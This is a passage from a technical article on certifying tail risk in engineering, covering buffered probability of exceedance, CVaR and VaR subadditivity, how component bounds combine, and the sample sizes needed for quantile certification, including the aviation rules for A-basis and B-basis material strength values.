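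Engineers also use bPOE because it makes the search for a good design easier. Rockafellar (2015), in *Convexity and Reliability in Engineering Optimization*, explains that bPOE is quasi-convex, which means that if two losses both have a bPOE of at most α at a threshold v, so does any weighted average of them. Because of the equivalence with CVaR, both losses have a CVaR(α) of at most v. CVaR is convex, so the weighted average also has a CVaR(α) of at most v, and therefore a bPOE of at most α.

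The exceedance probability does not have this property. Suppose one loss is 100 in 1% of conditions, another is 100 in a different 1%, and both are 0 otherwise. Their equal-weight average is 50 in 2% of conditions. At v = 10, the exceedance probability is 0.01 for each loss and 0.02 for their average, while bPOE is 0.1 for all three.

If the loss is a convex function of the design variables, the designs that meet a bPOE limit form a convex set. If the cost to be minimised is also convex, any design that costs less than all nearby designs has the lowest cost overall. A limit on the exceedance probability does not guarantee this. *Buffered probability of exceedance* (2018) shows that minimising bPOE reduces to linear programming, a standard, fast type of optimisation, when there are finitely many scenarios and linear constraints define the permitted set. Citing earlier work by Mafusalov and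 Uryasev, Kouri adds that bPOE is the smallest upper bound on the exceedance probability that is quasi-convex, monotone and closed (a technical continuity condition), so any other upper bound with these properties is at least as conservative.

In the truss problem, the failure probability had to be at most 0.00135. Rockafellar and Royset applied this limit to the buffered probability instead and obtained a design with a failure probability of 0.00047. It used about 15% more material than a design that an earlier algorithm had found for the ordinary limit, although the earlier design slightly exceeded that limit, at 0.00153. The buffered calculation took 19 seconds on a laptop, while the earlier algorithm took more than an hour, though Rockafellar and Royset acknowledge that a better implementation would narrow the gap.

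Raising the buffered limit to 0.0041, the buffered probability of the earlier design, gave almost the same truss. Chaudhuri and colleagues similarly found that, for a short column under uncertain loads, the two methods gave nearly identical trade-offs between cross-sectional area and failure probability once they adjusted the limits. In these two problems, the buffered probability made optimisation easier but did not lead to a different kind of structure.

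In *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods*, Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026) present the buffered failure probability as a conservative alternative to the ordinary one, which remains in use. They note that estimating either by plain simulation takes thousands of model runs or more.

### Multiplying existing limits by e

Uryasev and Pertaia propose a simple way to make existing safety rules account for the size of losses. They keep the threshold, multiply the permitted probability by e, and apply the new limit to bPOE. A rule that allows losses above v with probability up to 0.01 would become bPOE(v) ≤ 0.0272. This limits CVaR, the average of the worst 2.72% of losses, to at most v. The two rules are equivalent for exponentially distributed losses, but the new one is stricter for losses with heavier tails.

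*Buffered Probability of Exceedance (bPOE) Ratings for Synthetic Instruments* first suggested using limits on bPOE for credit ratings. In the paper's rating table, an AA company has a 0.02% probability of default within a year. The corresponding limit on bPOE would be 0.054%, with the company's equity as the threshold for its losses. The motivating case is the insurer AIG, which kept an AAA rating despite an extremely large exposure to unlikely losses, and which the US government bailed out for $85 billion in 2008.

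The rule can detect such an exposure. Suppose a company loses 1,000 times its equity with probability 0.01% and nothing otherwise. Its default probability qualifies it for an AA rating, but its bPOE is 0.0001 × 1,000 = 10%, far above the AA limit and just within the scaled limit of 10.2% for a B rating. The rule also restricts very large losses in general. With v = 10, an original limit of 1% and no negative losses, the permitted probability of a loss of 1,000 or more falls from 0.01 to about 0.00027.

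For light tails, however, the new rule is weaker than the old one. With an original limit of 1%, the new rule allows an exceedance probability of 1.36% for uniformly distributed losses and 1.06% for normally distributed losses, compared with 0.68% for Pareto losses with a = 2. In an extreme case, a system that loses 10.01 in 2.7% of uses and nothing otherwise passes the new rule at v = 10, although it fails 2.7 times as often as the old rule allowed. Uryasev and Pertaia write of both supplementing and replacing the existing requirements. Only supplementing them is safe, because a limit of eα on bPOE guarantees an exceedance probability of at most eα, not α.

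The factor e is also a convention. It matches the old and new limits for exponential losses, but there is no general reason to use that distribution as the reference. In the credit-risk example from the previous section, where CVaR at α = 0.05 equals VaR at α = 0.01, the matching factor would be 5. If the original limit is above 1/e (about 37%), the scaled limit is above 100% and has no effect. This happens in the rating table, where the lowest category's three-year default probability of 40.83% becomes 111%.

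Uryasev and Pertaia's ceramic example shows that strong pieces can compensate for ones with no strength. Suppose 0.9% of pieces have zero strength, and the original rule allows 1% to be weaker than a required strength. The material passes the original rule if all the other pieces are strong enough. The new rule requires the weakest 2.72% to average at least the required strength. Since 0.9% have zero strength, the next 1.82% must average about 1.5 times the required strength. The material therefore passes the new rule if all its other pieces are at least 50% stronger than required.

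Changes in losses below the threshold can also determine whether a system passes. If the two losses of 6 in the ten-outcome system rise to 9, bPOE at v = 10 rises from 0.3 to 0.4. An original limit of 0.12 scales to about 0.33, so the system passes before the change and fails after it. The same single outcome exceeds the threshold both times.

Chaudhuri and colleagues regard this sensitivity to near-failures as an advantage, because experts often choose thresholds by judgement and may later revise them. In their example, a loss is −1 with probability 0.8, 0 with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.1. Moving the threshold from just below 0 to exactly 0 halves the exceedance probability, from 0.2 to 0.1, but bPOE stays at about 0.3. This argument is persuasive when nobody knows exactly where failure begins, but weaker when the threshold is a physical boundary such as the top of a levee,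 since water that stops just below the top causes no flooding.

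## Do bounds for separate parts combine into a bound for the whole?

Testers often have to certify the parts of a system separately because they can't test the whole. If the total loss is the sum of the parts' losses, a tester can add bounds on CVaR at the same tail level and get a valid bound for the total. This doesn't work for VaR, where the tester has to add the tail levels as well as the bounds.

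### The four coherence axioms

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a risk measure ρ should have, and called a measure with all four "coherent". Each property lets a tester reuse a certificate in a different way.

| Axiom | Statement | What it means for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If L₁ ≤ L₂ in every outcome, then ρ(L₁) ≤ ρ(L₂) | A certificate for a pessimistic model of a system also covers the system |
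| Translation equivariance | ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c for any constant c | A known fixed cost raises the bound by the same amount |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(hL) = hρ(L) for any h ≥ 0 | A change of units or of exposure rescales the bound |
| Subadditivity | ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂) | The sum of the parts' bounds is a bound for the whole |

VaR and CVaR both have the first three properties, but only CVaR always has the fourth.

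The confidence errors also add, as they do for several quantile bounds on one loss, so the sum of two bounds at δ = 0.05 can have a confidence error of up to 0.10.

### Two components

Suppose a system has two independent components, each of which loses 100 with probability 0.04 and nothing otherwise. At α = 0.05, each component's VaR is 0, because it has a loss in only 4% of uses. But at least one component has a loss in 1 − 0.96² = 7.84% of uses, so the VaR of the total loss is 100. A tester who added the two VaRs would certify a false bound of 0.

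The worst 5% of a component's outcomes consists of the 4% in which it fails and 1% in which it loses nothing, so its CVaR is 80. Both components fail in 0.16% of uses, and exactly one fails in 7.68%. The worst 5% for the total therefore consists of 0.16% with a loss of 200 and 4.84% with a loss of 100, which gives a CVaR of 103.2. The sum of the separate CVaRs, 160, is a valid bound on the total's CVaR.

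In this system, the sum of the components' VaRs fails to bound the system's VaR only at tail levels from 0.04 to just under 0.0784. Below 0.04, each component's VaR is 100, and their sum of 200 is a valid bound. A tester who doesn't know the loss distribution cannot tell whether a given tail level falls in the range where the sum fails.

Changing how the failures coincide, while leaving each component's own failure probability at 0.04, gives these results:

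| When the components fail | Probability of any loss | VaR(0.05) of the total | CVaR(0.05) of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0.08 | 100 | 100 |
| Independently | 0.0784 | 100 | 103.2 |
| Always together | 0.04 | 0 | 160 |

VaR is lowest when a common cause always destroys both components at once, because losses are then rarer, though twice as large. CVaR is highest in that case and equals the sum of the separate CVaRs.

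Acerbi and colleagues give an example with two bonds that never default together. Each bond pays 70 with probability 3%, 90 with probability 2%, and 100 otherwise. They calculate a VaR(0.05) of 8.9 for each bond and 27.8 for the pair. (Each bond's two worst payouts have a combined probability of exactly 5%, so its VaR would be −1.1 under the definition in the first section, which would make the violation larger.) CVaR is 20.9 for each bond and 27.8 for the pair. An investor who minimised VaR would put all the money into one bond.

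The problem mattered in practice because companies without a firm-wide risk model commonly added up the VaRs of their trading desks, as Acerbi and colleagues reported in 2001. For some loss distributions, this sum is an upper bound on the firm's VaR. Emmer and colleagues list several, including jointly normal losses with α below 0.5. For independent, identically distributed losses whose tail probability falls like x⁻ʳ, VaR is subadditive in the limit of small α if r is at least 1, but not if r is smaller.

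When r is below 1, the mean loss is infinite and diversification can increase risk. Vincent (2025), in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, gives conditions under which spreading exposure over several independent risks makes large losses more likely than putting it all on one risk chosen at random. *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean* (2026) identifies a class of losses for which the VaR of a sum is at least the sum of the VaRs at every tail level. CVaR is infinite for such losses, so it remains subadditive but gives no useful bound.

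### Why CVaR is subadditive

Embrechts and Wang (2015), in *Seven Proofs for the Subadditivity of Expected Shortfall*, include a short proof based on the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. Let t₁ and t₂ be the VaRs of the two losses at level α. These values attain the minimum in the formula, so

CVaR(L₁) + CVaR(L₂) = t₁ + t₂ + E[(L₁ − t₁)⁺ + (L₂ − t₂)⁺]/α.

For any two numbers, (x + y)⁺ is at most x⁺ + y⁺, because a negative number can offset a positive one only if they are added first. The right-hand side is therefore at least

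(t₁ + t₂) + E[(L₁ + L₂ − (t₁ + t₂))⁺]/α.

This is the expression in the formula for the total loss, evaluated at t = t₁ + t₂. CVaR(L₁ + L₂) is the minimum of that expression over all t, so it cannot exceed the value at t₁ + t₂.

In the two-component system, t₁ and t₂ are both 0, and the expression for the total at t = 0 is 8/0.05 = 160. Its minimum, at t = 100, is 100 + 0.16/0.05 = 103.2. The proof holds however the losses depend on each other, so a tester who knows nothing about common causes of failure can still add the bounds.

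The result requires the definition of CVaR that splits atoms. Acerbi and Tasche point out that the plain mean of the losses at or beyond VaR can violate subadditivity when the distribution has jumps. In the two-component system, that mean is 4 for each component but about 102 for the total.

### Adding the tail levels

Bounds on VaR and on exceedance probabilities combine by a different rule. If L₁ exceeds v₁ with probability at most α₁, and L₂ exceeds v₂ with probability at most α₂, then L₁ + L₂ exceeds v₁ + v₂ with probability at most α₁ + α₂. This is because the total can exceed v₁ + v₂ only if at least one part exceeds its own threshold, and the probability of at least one of two events is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). The union bound too needs no assumption about dependence.

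Embrechts (2017), in *Quantile-based Risk Sharing and Equilibria*, states the rule for VaR:

VaR(α₁ + α₂) of the total ≤ VaR(α₁) of L₁ + VaR(α₂) of L₂.

In the two-component system, VaR(0.04) is 0 for each part, so VaR(0.08) is at most 0 for the total. The level 0.08 is close to the lowest at which this bound holds, since the total is positive in 7.84% of uses.

To bound the total at α = 0.05, the tester has to divide 0.05 between the components. An equal split gives VaR(0.025) = 100 for each and a bound of 200. Assigning 0.04 to one component and 0.01 to the other gives 0 + 100 = 100, which is the true VaR of the total. The tester should choose the split before seeing the data or use bounds that hold at all levels at once, because picking the most favourable split afterwards raises the chance of a false certificate.

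A failure budget applies the same rule. Suppose a system of ten components fails if any component fails, and may fail in at most one use in 1,000. The designer can give each component a budget of one failure in 10,000 uses, or give a larger share to components that are expensive to improve. If each component stays within its share and the shares add up to no more than one in 1,000, the system meets its limit. Separate teams can therefore work on the components without knowing how the components' failures are related. The designer must also divide the confidence error. For a total of 0.05, each of the ten certificates can have a confidence error of 0.005.

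The bound is close to the true probability if failures are rare and independent. Ten independent components that each fail once in 10,000 uses cause a system failure with probability 0.00099955, against a bound of 0.001. But if all ten always fail together, the true probability is 0.0001 and the bound is ten times too high. The failure probability allowed for each component is also very small in large systems. Kouri mentions memory circuits with millions of identical cells, where a rare event in one cell may cause the whole circuit to fail. With a million cells and a limit of 1% for the circuit, each cell may fail with probability at most 0.00000001.

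Embrechts, Liu and Wang (2017), in *Quantile-based Risk Sharing*, derive the rules for VaR and CVaR from a single inequality. It applies to a measure that leaves out the worst fraction β of outcomes and averages VaR over the next fraction α. When losses are added, the total's β is the sum of the parts' β values, while its α is the largest of the parts' α values. CVaR is the case where β = 0, so its tail level doesn't grow. VaR is the limit as α shrinks to zero, so its tail levels add up. *Convolution Bounds on Quantile Aggregation* (2020) extends the inequality to losses without finite means.

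The VaR rule cannot be improved in general. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2021) recount that when a total loss can be divided among several parties in any way, the smallest achievable sum of their VaRs is the VaR of the total at the sum of their levels. For example, if a firm loses 100 on every use and assigns each loss to one of 20 desks at random, each desk loses 100 in 5% of uses. Each desk's VaR(0.05) is therefore 0, and a regulator who looked only at the desks' VaRs would see no risk. Each desk's CVaR(0.05) is 100, so a regulator who added the CVaRs would see a large exposure of 2,000, although this is 20 times the actual loss.

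Neither rule gives a tight bound for many independent parts. With 100 independent components like those above, adding the CVaRs gives a bound of 8,000, while the CVaR(0.05) of the total is about 850. The best split of the tail level gives a VaR(0.05) bound of 9,900, while the true value is 700. The CVaR bound of 8,000 is exact if all 100 components always fail together, so a tester needs evidence about dependence between the components to justify a lower bound.

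### How bounds on bPOE combine

Since bPOE is the inverse of CVaR, it has a similar rule for sums. If bPOE is at most α for L₁ at v₁ and for L₂ at v₂, then it is still at most α for L₁ + L₂ at v₁ + v₂. In the two-component system, bPOE at 80 is 0.05 for each component, so bPOE at 160 is at most 0.05 for the total, and its actual value is about 0.003. The union bound gives a limit of only 0.08 on the probability of a total loss above 160.

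bPOE at a fixed threshold satisfies only one of the four axioms, monotonicity. Doubling a loss does not double its bPOE, and adding a constant to a loss does not raise its bPOE by that constant, although scaling or shifting the threshold along with the loss leaves bPOE unchanged. Subadditivity also fails at a fixed threshold. If two parts each always lose 6, each part has a bPOE of 0 at v = 10, but their total loss of 12 has a bPOE of 1.

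The parts may also be operating conditions, such as day and night, rather than components. The system is in one condition at a time, so its loss distribution is a weighted mixture of the distributions for each condition. Exceedance probabilities therefore combine exactly. If a system spends half its time in each of two conditions, its exceedance probability is the average of the exceedance probabilities for the two conditions.

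*Buffered probability of exceedance* shows that bPOE is concave under mixing, so the bPOE of a mixture is at least the weighted average of its parts' bPOEs and can be much higher. Suppose a system always loses 9.9 by day, and at night loses 100 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise. At v = 10, bPOE is 0 by day and 0.1 at night, but if day and night are equally common it is 0.545 overall. The daytime losses never reach 10, but in the mixture they become part of the buffer for the large losses at night. CVaR has the same problem, with CVaR(0.1) equal to 9.9 by day, 10 at night and about 14.4 overall.

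To certify CVaR for such a system, the tester can fix one level t for all conditions, bound the expected excess E[(L − t)⁺] in each, and put the weighted average of these bounds into the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. With t = 9.9, the expected excess is 0 by day and 0.901 at night, so the formula gives 9.9 + 0.4505/0.1 = 14.405, the exact CVaR.

### CVaR as a worst case over distribution shifts

CVaR is also the largest mean loss that results from changing the probabilities of outcomes within a limit. Let Q be the factor by which the probability of each outcome changes, with E[Q] = 1 so that the new probabilities still add up to one. Then

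CVaR(α) = max { E[QL] : 0 ≤ Q ≤ 1/α, E[Q] = 1 }.

This is the dual form of CVaR. To see that no permitted Q gives a mean above CVaR, take any t. Since E[Q] = 1,

E[QL] = t + E[Q(L − t)] ≤ t + E[(L − t)⁺]/α,

and the smallest value of the right-hand side over t is CVaR(α). The maximum is reached by multiplying the probabilities of the worst α of outcomes by 1/α and reducing the rest to zero, with an intermediate factor for an atom that the tail level splits.

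*An elementary proof of the dual representation of Expected Shortfall* (2023) derives subadditivity directly from this form. Under any permitted reweighting, the mean total loss is the sum of the parts' means, and each part's mean is at most its own maximum over all permitted reweightings. In the two-component system, a reweighting by a factor of up to 20 can raise either component's failure probability from 0.04 to 0.8. If the components are independent, no single permitted reweighting can do this for both, so the CVaR of the total is below 160.

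Rockafellar and Royset, in *Risk Measures in Engineering Design under Uncertainty*, interpret the dual form as distrust of the probability model. A decision-maker who cares only about the mean, but suspects the true probabilities may be up to 1/α times the stated ones, evaluates a system by its CVaR.

A CVaR certificate therefore also covers some changes between testing and operation. If CVaR(0.01) is at most 10, the mean loss is at most 10 in any environment where no outcome is more than 100 times as probable as in testing. Embrechts and Wang connect a version of this result to stress testing. For example, if night-time uses make up at least 1% of all uses, their mean loss is at most CVaR(0.01), even if the tester never analysed them separately.

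The certificate limits only the mean loss after a shift of that size. For a smaller shift, it also limits part of the tail. If probabilities rise by a factor of at most 5, the bound on CVaR(0.01) becomes a bound on CVaR(0.05) in the new environment, because the factors of 5 and 20 multiply to 100. A VaR certificate weakens similarly, since a level that losses exceeded with probability at most 0.01 before the shift is exceeded with probability at most 0.05 after it. But the VaR certificate guarantees nothing after a hundredfold shift, and it never limits the mean unless there is a support bound B. Shapiro and Li (2026) note in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* that VaR has no dual form of this kind.

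bPOE measures how large a shift the system can tolerate. If bPOE at v is 0.02, the mean loss stays at or below v as long as no probability rises by a factor of more than 1/0.02 = 50.

For a pass/fail loss with failure probability p, CVaR(α) is p/α, capped at 1. In the first section's example, where p = 0.1 and α = 0.2, Rockafellar and Royset get a CVaR of 0.5 by multiplying the probability of failure by 5 and that of success by 5/9. Certifying that CVaR(0.01) is at most 0.05 is the same as certifying that p is at most 0.0005, so the failure rate after a hundredfold shift is at most 5%. An ordinary bound on p gives the same protection, since a tester can multiply it by any factor. If p may be 0.01 or more, the bound on CVaR(0.01) is 1, the largest value it can take.

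None of these guarantees covers an outcome that had zero probability in testing, because multiplying zero by 100 still gives zero. A type of sensor fault or road surface absent from the test distribution is outside the permitted set, even if the change may seem small to an engineer.

### Should a risk measure have to be subadditive?

Acerbi and Tasche argue that bounds for separate parts should combine into a bound for the whole, and they refuse to call a measure without this property a risk measure. They compare using VaR to measure risk to using a barometer to measure temperature. Their practical argument is that if each branch of a bank holds enough capital for its own risk, the regulator should be able to conclude that the bank as a whole holds enough. With VaR, this conclusion may be false.

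VaR is subadditive for many common distributions, but this doesn't help a tester who wants a distribution-free certificate, since the two-component system is an ordinary case in which adding VaRs fails. The union bound works for any distribution. If the regulator gives each of ten branches a tail level of 0.001, the sum of their VaR bounds is a valid VaR(0.01) bound for the bank, though each branch then has to certify a much rarer loss.

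*Can a Coherent Risk Measure Be Too Subadditive?* raises the opposite concern, that subadditivity can reduce capital too much after a merger. For example, at α = 0.03 each of the two components has a CVaR of 100 and holds that much capital, so neither can fall short. If they merge and hold their joint CVaR of about 105, they are about 95 short when both fail. The paper proposes an additional "regulator's condition", which VaR satisfies at a suitable level. But VaR doesn't prevent the shortfall in this example either. The components' VaRs total 200, while the merged system's VaR is 100, which leaves it 100 short if both fail.

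This objection concerns recalculating the capital after a merger, not adding certificates. A tester who adds the two bounds gets 200, which covers even a double failure. Subadditivity guarantees that the sum is high enough but does not require anyone to reduce it.

*Bigger Is Not Always Safer* (Rau-Bredow, 2019) argues that bank mergers can create extra risk, for example by increasing the payouts of a deposit insurance scheme. Limited liability can have a similar effect. Someone who owns two separate companies, each with equity of 50, loses 50 if one of them loses 100. If the companies merge, the owner loses the full 100. Defenders of the subadditivity axiom can answer that it concerns the sum of two fixed losses, whereas the merger changed the owner's loss. This defence limits the axiom's use, because joining two parts often changes how they behave. If two batteries share a casing and a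 fire in one ignites the other, separate tests of each battery reveal little about the pair, and neither adding CVaRs nor adding tail levels gives a valid bound.

Coherence also has a statistical drawback. Shapiro and Li prove that every coherent measure that depends only on the loss distribution is sensitive to rare, extreme losses, as CVaR is.

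## How many samples does it take to certify a quantile or an exceedance probability?

A tester needs 299 trials without an exceedance to certify with 95% confidence that the loss exceeds a threshold in at most 1% of uses. For a limit of one in 10,000, the tester needs 29,956 such trials, and for one in a billion, about 3 billion. The same numbers apply to VaR at the corresponding tail levels. They don't depend on how large the losses can be or on the shape of their distribution, because the tester only counts losses above the threshold.

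### The exact bound on an exceedance probability

Call a loss above the threshold v a failure, and let p = P(L > v) be its unknown probability. In n independent trials, the number of failures K has a binomial distribution:

P(K ≤ k) = sum over i from 0 to k of [n!/(i!(n − i)!)] · pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ.

For k below n, the probability of k or fewer failures falls as p rises. A tester who has seen k failures sets the upper bound U to the largest p at which this probability is at least δ. *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) introduced limits of this kind in a two-sided form.

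U is a valid certificate because the probability that it falls below the true p is less than δ. U is below p only if, under the true p, the probability of k or fewer failures is less than δ. Let k* be the largest count for which this holds. The certificate is then false exactly when K ≤ k*, which has probability less than δ by the choice of k*. The argument works for every p and every n, however small.

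With no failures, the condition becomes (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ δ, so

U = 1 − δ^(1/n),

which is about ln(1/δ)/n when n is large. At δ = 0.05 this is about 3/n. The formula gives these numbers of failure-free trials:

| Failure rate to certify | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 3.0 × 10⁹ | about 4.6 × 10⁹ | about 6.9 × 10⁹ |

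Increasing confidence by reducing δ by a factor of 50 takes only 2.3 times as many trials, whereas certifying a failure rate 100 times lower takes 100 times as many. At one trial per second, 3 billion trials would take 95 years.

A system has to be much better than the limit to pass such a test reliably. One that fails in 0.5% of uses meets a limit of 1%, but gets through 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. The tester can make the test fairer by running more trials and allowing some failures:

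| Failures allowed (limit 1%, δ = 0.05) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials needed | 299 | 473 | 628 | 913 | 1,568 | 11,691 |

The system with a failure rate of 0.5% would almost always pass the largest of these tests.

The tester has to choose the number of trials beforehand. Suppose a system fails in just over 1% of uses. A tester accepts it if 299 trials produce no failures, but after exactly one failure extends the test to 473 trials and accepts the system if there are no more. Either test alone would accept the system about 5% of the time, but this policy accepts it about 7.6% of the time. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, avoid the problem with a confidence sequence, a series of bounds, one for each number of trials, that all hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The tester can then stop at any time, but the bound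 is somewhat looser.

Many common formulas for bounding p do not guarantee their stated confidence. The simplest adds a multiple of the standard error to the observed failure rate, which gives an upper bound of zero after any failure-free test. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, list several more refined formulas that also lack the guarantee, including the popular Wilson interval. They note that no method can improve on the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound without adding artificial randomness. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), some regulators require exact intervals because these guarantee the stated confidence.

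The bound is often more conservative than δ requires because the number of failures is a whole number. With ten trials and a true failure rate of 0.3, the 95% bound is false only if there are no failures, which happens 2.8% of the time, and with a true rate of 0.2 it is never false.

### The order-statistic bound on a quantile

For VaR, the tester fixes the tail level α and takes the bound from the sorted losses. The r-th largest loss in the sample is a certificate for VaR(α) if

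P(K ≤ r − 1) ≤ δ, where K is binomial with n trials and probability α.

The proof is again a counting argument. The r-th largest loss is below VaR(α) exactly when fewer than r of the sampled losses are at or above VaR(α). By the definition of VaR, each loss is at or above VaR(α) with probability at least α. The chance of fewer than r such losses is therefore at most P(K ≤ r − 1), which is at most δ.

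The tester should use the largest r that satisfies the condition, since this gives the lowest upper bound. With 1,000 losses and α = 0.01, about ten losses should fall in the worst 1% of the distribution. The chance that four or fewer do is 2.9%, and the chance that five or fewer do is 6.6%, so at δ = 0.05 the certified bound is the fifth-largest loss.

The quantile bound is the Clopper–Pearson test in another form. Suppose a rule requires VaR(0.01) to be at most v. The quantile bound, here the fifth-largest of 1,000 losses, is at most v exactly when no more than four losses exceed v. The Clopper–Pearson bound on P(L > v) is 0.0091 with four exceedances, which meets the limit of 0.01, but rises to 0.0105 with five. Vincent and colleagues treat the two as equivalent tests with the same minimum sample size. They trace the quantile bound to 1945 and remark that many practitioners seem unaware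 of it.

In the simplest case, r = 1 and the certificate is the largest loss in the sample. Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, derive this case differently and use it to check robot controllers. Their bound holds with probability at least 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ for any distribution. For each combination of three distributions and four tail levels, they drew 5,000 samples 30 times, and all 360 bounds were above the estimated VaR.

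With 5,000 losses, the largest loss is a looser bound than necessary. At α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the 38th-largest is also a valid certificate. For a standard normal loss, whose VaR(0.01) is 2.33, the 38th-largest is typically about 2.43 and the largest about 3.6.

Neither the quantile bound nor the exceedance bound needs a support bound B. If the largest of the 5,000 losses were a million times bigger, the 38th-largest would stay the same. Bounds on CVaR do need some prior limit on the tail, as the second section showed, and Vincent and colleagues point out that bounds on the mean do too.

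The method has a minimum sample size, and no distribution-free method can avoid it. Suppose a system loses M with probability very slightly above 0.01 and nothing otherwise, so that its VaR(0.01) is M. The probability that 298 samples are all zero is just above 0.05. If a method gives any finite bound after 298 zeros, M could be higher than that bound, and the method would then be wrong more than 5% of the time.

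With fewer trials, the tester has to accept less confidence or assume a shape for the distribution. The National Academies' *Testing of Body Armor Materials* (2012) works through an example with 15 measurements, where the tester wants an upper bound on the 95th percentile with 90% confidence. The largest measurement, 1.64, is an upper bound with only 54% confidence, and reaching 90% this way would take 45 measurements. Assuming a normal distribution gives an upper bound of 2.26 with 90% confidence from the same 15 measurements.

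### Certifying every quantile at once

The order-statistic bound covers one tail level, chosen in advance. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality covers all of them together. For δ up to 0.5, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(L > z) ≤ (fraction of sampled losses above z) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) for every z.

The tester can therefore look at the data first and choose a threshold afterwards. With 1,000 losses and δ = 0.05, the added margin is 0.0387. This is a modest price in the middle of the distribution but a very high one in the tail:

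| Losses above the level, out of 1,000 | Clopper–Pearson bound for that level alone | DKW bound |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.526 | 0.539 |
| 10 | 0.0169 | 0.0487 |
| 0 | 0.0030 | 0.0387 |

The DKW margin is the same at every level, but sampling error varies with the level. The standard error of the observed fraction is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.016 at p = 0.5 and 0.003 at p = 0.01, so a margin wide enough for the middle of the distribution is much too wide for the tail. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov method also uses a band of constant width, which explains why it performed so badly in Snell and colleagues' object-recognition experiment.

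Using the DKW inequality to certify an exceedance probability of at most α from failure-free trials requires ln(1/δ)/(2α²) trials, because the DKW margin must be at most α. For α = 0.01 this is 14,979 trials instead of 299, and for α = 0.0001 it is about 150 million instead of 29,956.

A tester who needs only a few quantiles can divide δ among them and use far fewer trials than the DKW inequality requires. Splitting δ = 0.05 equally among ten tail levels chosen in advance gives each bound a confidence error of 0.005. If the smallest level is 0.01, 528 trials are enough for order-statistic bounds at all ten. The DKW inequality is worth the extra trials mainly when the tester needs the whole distribution function, as for some bounds on CVaR.

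### A legally required quantile: the strength of aircraft materials

The US aviation regulation 14 CFR 25.613, *Material strength properties and material design values* (eCFR), requires manufacturers of large aircraft to design with a certified quantile of material strength. If the failure of a single member would destroy the integrity of a component, the material must reach the design strength with 99% probability, at 95% confidence. If other members would safely take over the load, 90% probability at 95% confidence is enough.

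Engineers call the 99% value the A-basis and the 90% value the B-basis. If the loss is defined as minus the strength, these values are certificates for VaR(0.01) and VaR(0.1) with δ = 0.05.

MIL-HDBK-17-1F's *Statistical Methods*, a chapter of the US military's handbook on composite materials, includes the order-statistic bound for both A-basis and B-basis values. An A-basis value requires at least 299 test pieces and a B-basis value at least 29. At these minimums, the value is the strength of the weakest piece. The A-basis value can instead be the strength of the second-weakest piece with 473 pieces, the third-weakest with 628 and the fifth-weakest with 913. These sample sizes match those in the table of permitted failures above, since using the fifth-weakest piece, for example, means allowing four pieces to be weaker than the certified strength.

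In Uryasev and Pertaia's example, someone replaces nine of 1,000 ceramic test pieces with pieces of zero strength. The A-basis value then falls to zero, as the second section showed, but Uryasev and Pertaia are right that the B-basis value hardly changes. For 1,000 pieces, the B-basis value is the strength of the 85th-weakest piece, which after the replacement is the 76th-weakest of the 991 original pieces that remain.

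If 0.9% of all the pieces a factory makes have zero strength, the true first percentile is still the strength of a sound piece, though lower than it would be without the defects. But a sample of 1,000 would contain five or more defective pieces about 95% of the time, and the certified strength would then be zero. The margin for sampling error therefore gives some protection against defects too rare to bring the true percentile down to zero.

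This protection weakens as defects become rarer. If 0.4% of pieces are defective, the sample contains four or fewer defective pieces 63% of the time, and the certified strength is then that of a sound piece. If 0.2% are defective, this happens 95% of the time. Uryasev and Pertaia's concern is therefore justified for a factory where one piece in 500 has no strength, but much less so at their own figure of nearly one in 100.

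### Assuming a shape to save tests

Breaking 299 pieces is expensive, so under MIL-HDBK-17-1F the analyst first tries to fit a Weibull, normal or lognormal distribution, and uses the distribution-free order-statistic bound only if none of them fits. For metals, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, accepts design values from the MMPDS handbook. MMPDS (2015) requires at least 299 tests for the distribution-free method but only 100 for fitting a Weibull or Pearson distribution directly.

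An example in MIL-HDBK-17-1F has normally distributed strengths with a mean of 1,000 megapascals and a standard deviation of 125, so the true first percentile is 709. For a sample with exactly this mean and standard deviation, the handbook's factors for the normal distribution give an A-basis value of 502 with 10 pieces, 665 with 100 and 696 with 1,000. Even 10 pieces therefore give a usable value, though a low one.

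The handbook also offers a method with a weaker assumption, that the logarithm of the distribution function is concave. Its A-basis value is

(strongest) × (weakest/strongest)ᵏ,

where k falls from 3.57 for 10 pieces to 1.31 for 100 and 1 for 299. If the weakest piece breaks at 800 and the strongest at 1,200, the values are 282, 706 and 800. At 299 pieces the formula simply gives the strength of the weakest piece, so the assumption no longer has any effect.

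A fitted distribution can mislead because the sample may contain none of the failures that matter. Suppose 1.5% of pieces have zero strength and the rest follow the normal distribution above. The true first percentile is then zero. A sample of 100 contains no defective piece 22% of the time, and in those cases the normal method certifies a strength of around 665. Checking the fit would not help, because the data look normal. The method therefore certifies too high a strength at least about 22% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With 299 pieces and the order-statistic bound, the tester would miss the defect only 1.1% of the time.

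### Independence and a matching test distribution

The distribution-free bounds still assume that the trials are independent and come from the same distribution as the uses.

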